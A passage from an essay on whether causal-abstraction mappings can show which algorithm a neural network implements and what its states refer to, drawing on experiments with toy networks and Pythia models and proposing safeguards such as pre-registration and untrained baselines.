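- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The proof builds the answers into the mapping. The second assumption ensures that a layer's activations always identify the input. A single real number can encode which input it was, because there are more real numbers than items on any list. The mapping can therefore give each of its variables complete information about the input, which is enough to look up the value of any step in the algorithm.

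Next, the tester swaps in one variable from another input, as before. The resulting combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so nothing yet fixes which activations it corresponds to. The third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the answer the algorithm requires, and the proof assigns the combination to those. The intervention therefore succeeds only because the mapping was constructed to make it succeed. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

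Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments about computation in physical objects decades earlier, but Geiger and colleagues consider this one stronger. It applies even if the mapping has to respect causes and interventions, a requirement many philosophers had expected to block such arguments.

### Mappings that people can actually learn

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of mappings and measured how often a swap produced the answer the algorithm required. The simplest mappings used the units as they were, others used linear changes of axes such as rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

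On the task with two pairs, they tried three algorithms. One compares both pairs, as in the circuit above. Another compares only the left pair before computing the answer, and the third stores the first item. For the two algorithms that make comparisons, linear mappings did much worse in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early. But flexible mappings scored nearly perfectly in every layer. They scored above 80% even on a network with random connection strengths that had never learned the task.

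Sutter and colleagues then tested four language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Only the two largest models learned to do this. Yet flexible mappings matched all four to an algorithm for the task before training, when their connection strengths were still random. The untrained models don't perform the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond what the theorem covers. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and improved roughly as the model did.

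One experiment by Sutter and colleagues is especially useful because they knew which algorithm each network used. The task has three pairs, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the others matches, then answers yes if both checks succeed. The researchers trained two networks, each to use a different one of these algorithms in its second layer, and then tested both networks for both algorithms.

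| Algorithm the network learned to use | Linear mapping, right algorithm | Linear mapping, wrong algorithm | Flexible mapping, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint checks, then "or" | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Two separate checks, then "and" | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

The linear mappings identified the algorithm that each network had learned. The flexible ones couldn't tell them apart.

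Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and that multi-layered reversible networks couldn't even learn them. This description fits only some of Sutter and colleagues' results. It is true of the algorithm that stores the first item, which stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible mapping was too small for that algorithm. They also failed with one training run of a Pythia model, and the smaller models needed extra numerical precision. But the flexible mappings did learn the interventions for the two algorithms that make comparisons and for most of the language models.

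### Which mappings should count

The natural response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. A rotation can't store a table of answers, so it can't carry out the theorem's construction. The limit also reflects what the rest of the network can readily use, not just the tester's taste. Baker and colleagues note that researchers generally regard information as more usable if a linear decoder can extract it. In many networks, the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a linear mapping finds roughly what that layer could extract in one step.

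The limit on the mapping's complexity can still be set in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that memorise sequences by storing each symbol as a direction in activation space and its position as a distance. A tester who allowed only linear mappings would miss this encoding. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a simple mapping may do some of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

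David Lewis answered Putnam that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that when use leaves a choice between candidates, reference goes to the more natural one. This would rule out "follows a type A recording", and perhaps the mappings in the theorem. Naturalness, if there is such a thing, also doesn't depend on an observer. But a tester has no way to measure it, and it doesn't help with the close cases, because a short opening note is at least as natural as a song type.

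Alternatively, we could begin with a theory of content that does not depend on the mapping, and accept only the mappings that agree with it. But on many accounts, a state's content depends on its causal role, and Geiger and colleagues point out that we identify this role by first deciding which algorithm the system implements. If any algorithm fits, so does almost any content. A theory based on training history avoids this problem. On such a theory, content depends on which conditions explain why training kept R, and the builders can investigate that without mapping R to an algorithm. This is the only reply that directly addresses the constitutive claim, but every dispute about the theory it starts from also applies to it, including whether the frog's state is about food.

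Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. Suppose a child has succeeded with shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If she uses the circuit, she should succeed with pairs of arrows, whereas a list of her past answers gives no basis for predicting how she will do with them. Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that generalisation matters. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, the flexible mapping failed completely on the random Pythia model. On the fully trained model, the flexible mapping still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well, although their discussion describes the failure as general.

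Requiring a mapping to generalise to new cases is a real constraint, because a tester can't make it succeed by wanting it to, but it is weaker as an account of reference. Geiger and colleagues treat generalisation as a mark of good explanation, and they think what makes an explanation good depends partly on the explainer's interests. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping between them is bizarre. Also, two candidate referents generalise equally well if they still occur together in the new cases, as short notes and type A songs might.

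### Four safeguards

These results suggest some precautions for anyone testing what a category state refers to.

| Safeguard | For the invented network | For the sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the candidates and the mapping beforehand | List song type, opening note and hum, and choose linear mappings, before making any swaps | Choose the cells, the time window and the candidate referents before playing any songs |
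| Repeat the analysis on an untrained system | Use the same network with random connection strengths | Use birds raised without hearing song B |
| Test on new kinds of input | Use new singers and sites, and recordings that set the cues in conflict | Use new singers, distances and altered songs |
| Report every mapping that fits equally well | Give the scores for "type A" and "short note" if they tie | Give the results for the song type and the motor programme if they tie |

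Fixing the analysis beforehand limits only the tester's freedom to choose among mappings. If she tries 20 unrelated mappings and each has a 5% chance of seeming to succeed by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Choosing one in advance brings this back to 5%. But the mapping is still her reading, and Quine's and Egan's arguments apply to it no matter when she chose it.

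Comparison with an untrained network provides a little more evidence. Suppose a mapping scores 95% on the trained network and the same procedure scores 50%, no better than chance, on the random one. The tester and her methods are the same, so the difference must come from the networks. This counts against the crude claim that a reading can find any meaning anywhere. If the random network scores 90%, most of the score came from the mapping. Neither result shows that training added reference rather than covariation in a convenient format. The comparison with birds is also looser, because a bird raised without song B still has an evolved auditory system, and a random network has nothing comparable.

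New inputs can similarly show that the tester is wrong. They answer Dennett's challenge on his own terms, by showing which description keeps predicting correctly, but Quine's remains because his alternative descriptions make the same predictions about every input anyone could choose.

Besides being honest, reporting the ties bears on the constitutive claim, because it shows which conclusions depend on a choice of reading. Suppose three mappings fit equally well. On one, R is about songs of type A. On another, it is about unbroken series of the parts of such songs, and on the third, as in Putnam's shift, it is about the recording that comes next. The same 20 activations are errors on all three, so the researcher can say that R was wrong 20 times without choosing among them, even if she can't say exactly what it was wrong about. But if "opens with a short note" fits equally well too, R made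 no errors on that reading, and she can't yet say that it was wrong 20 times.
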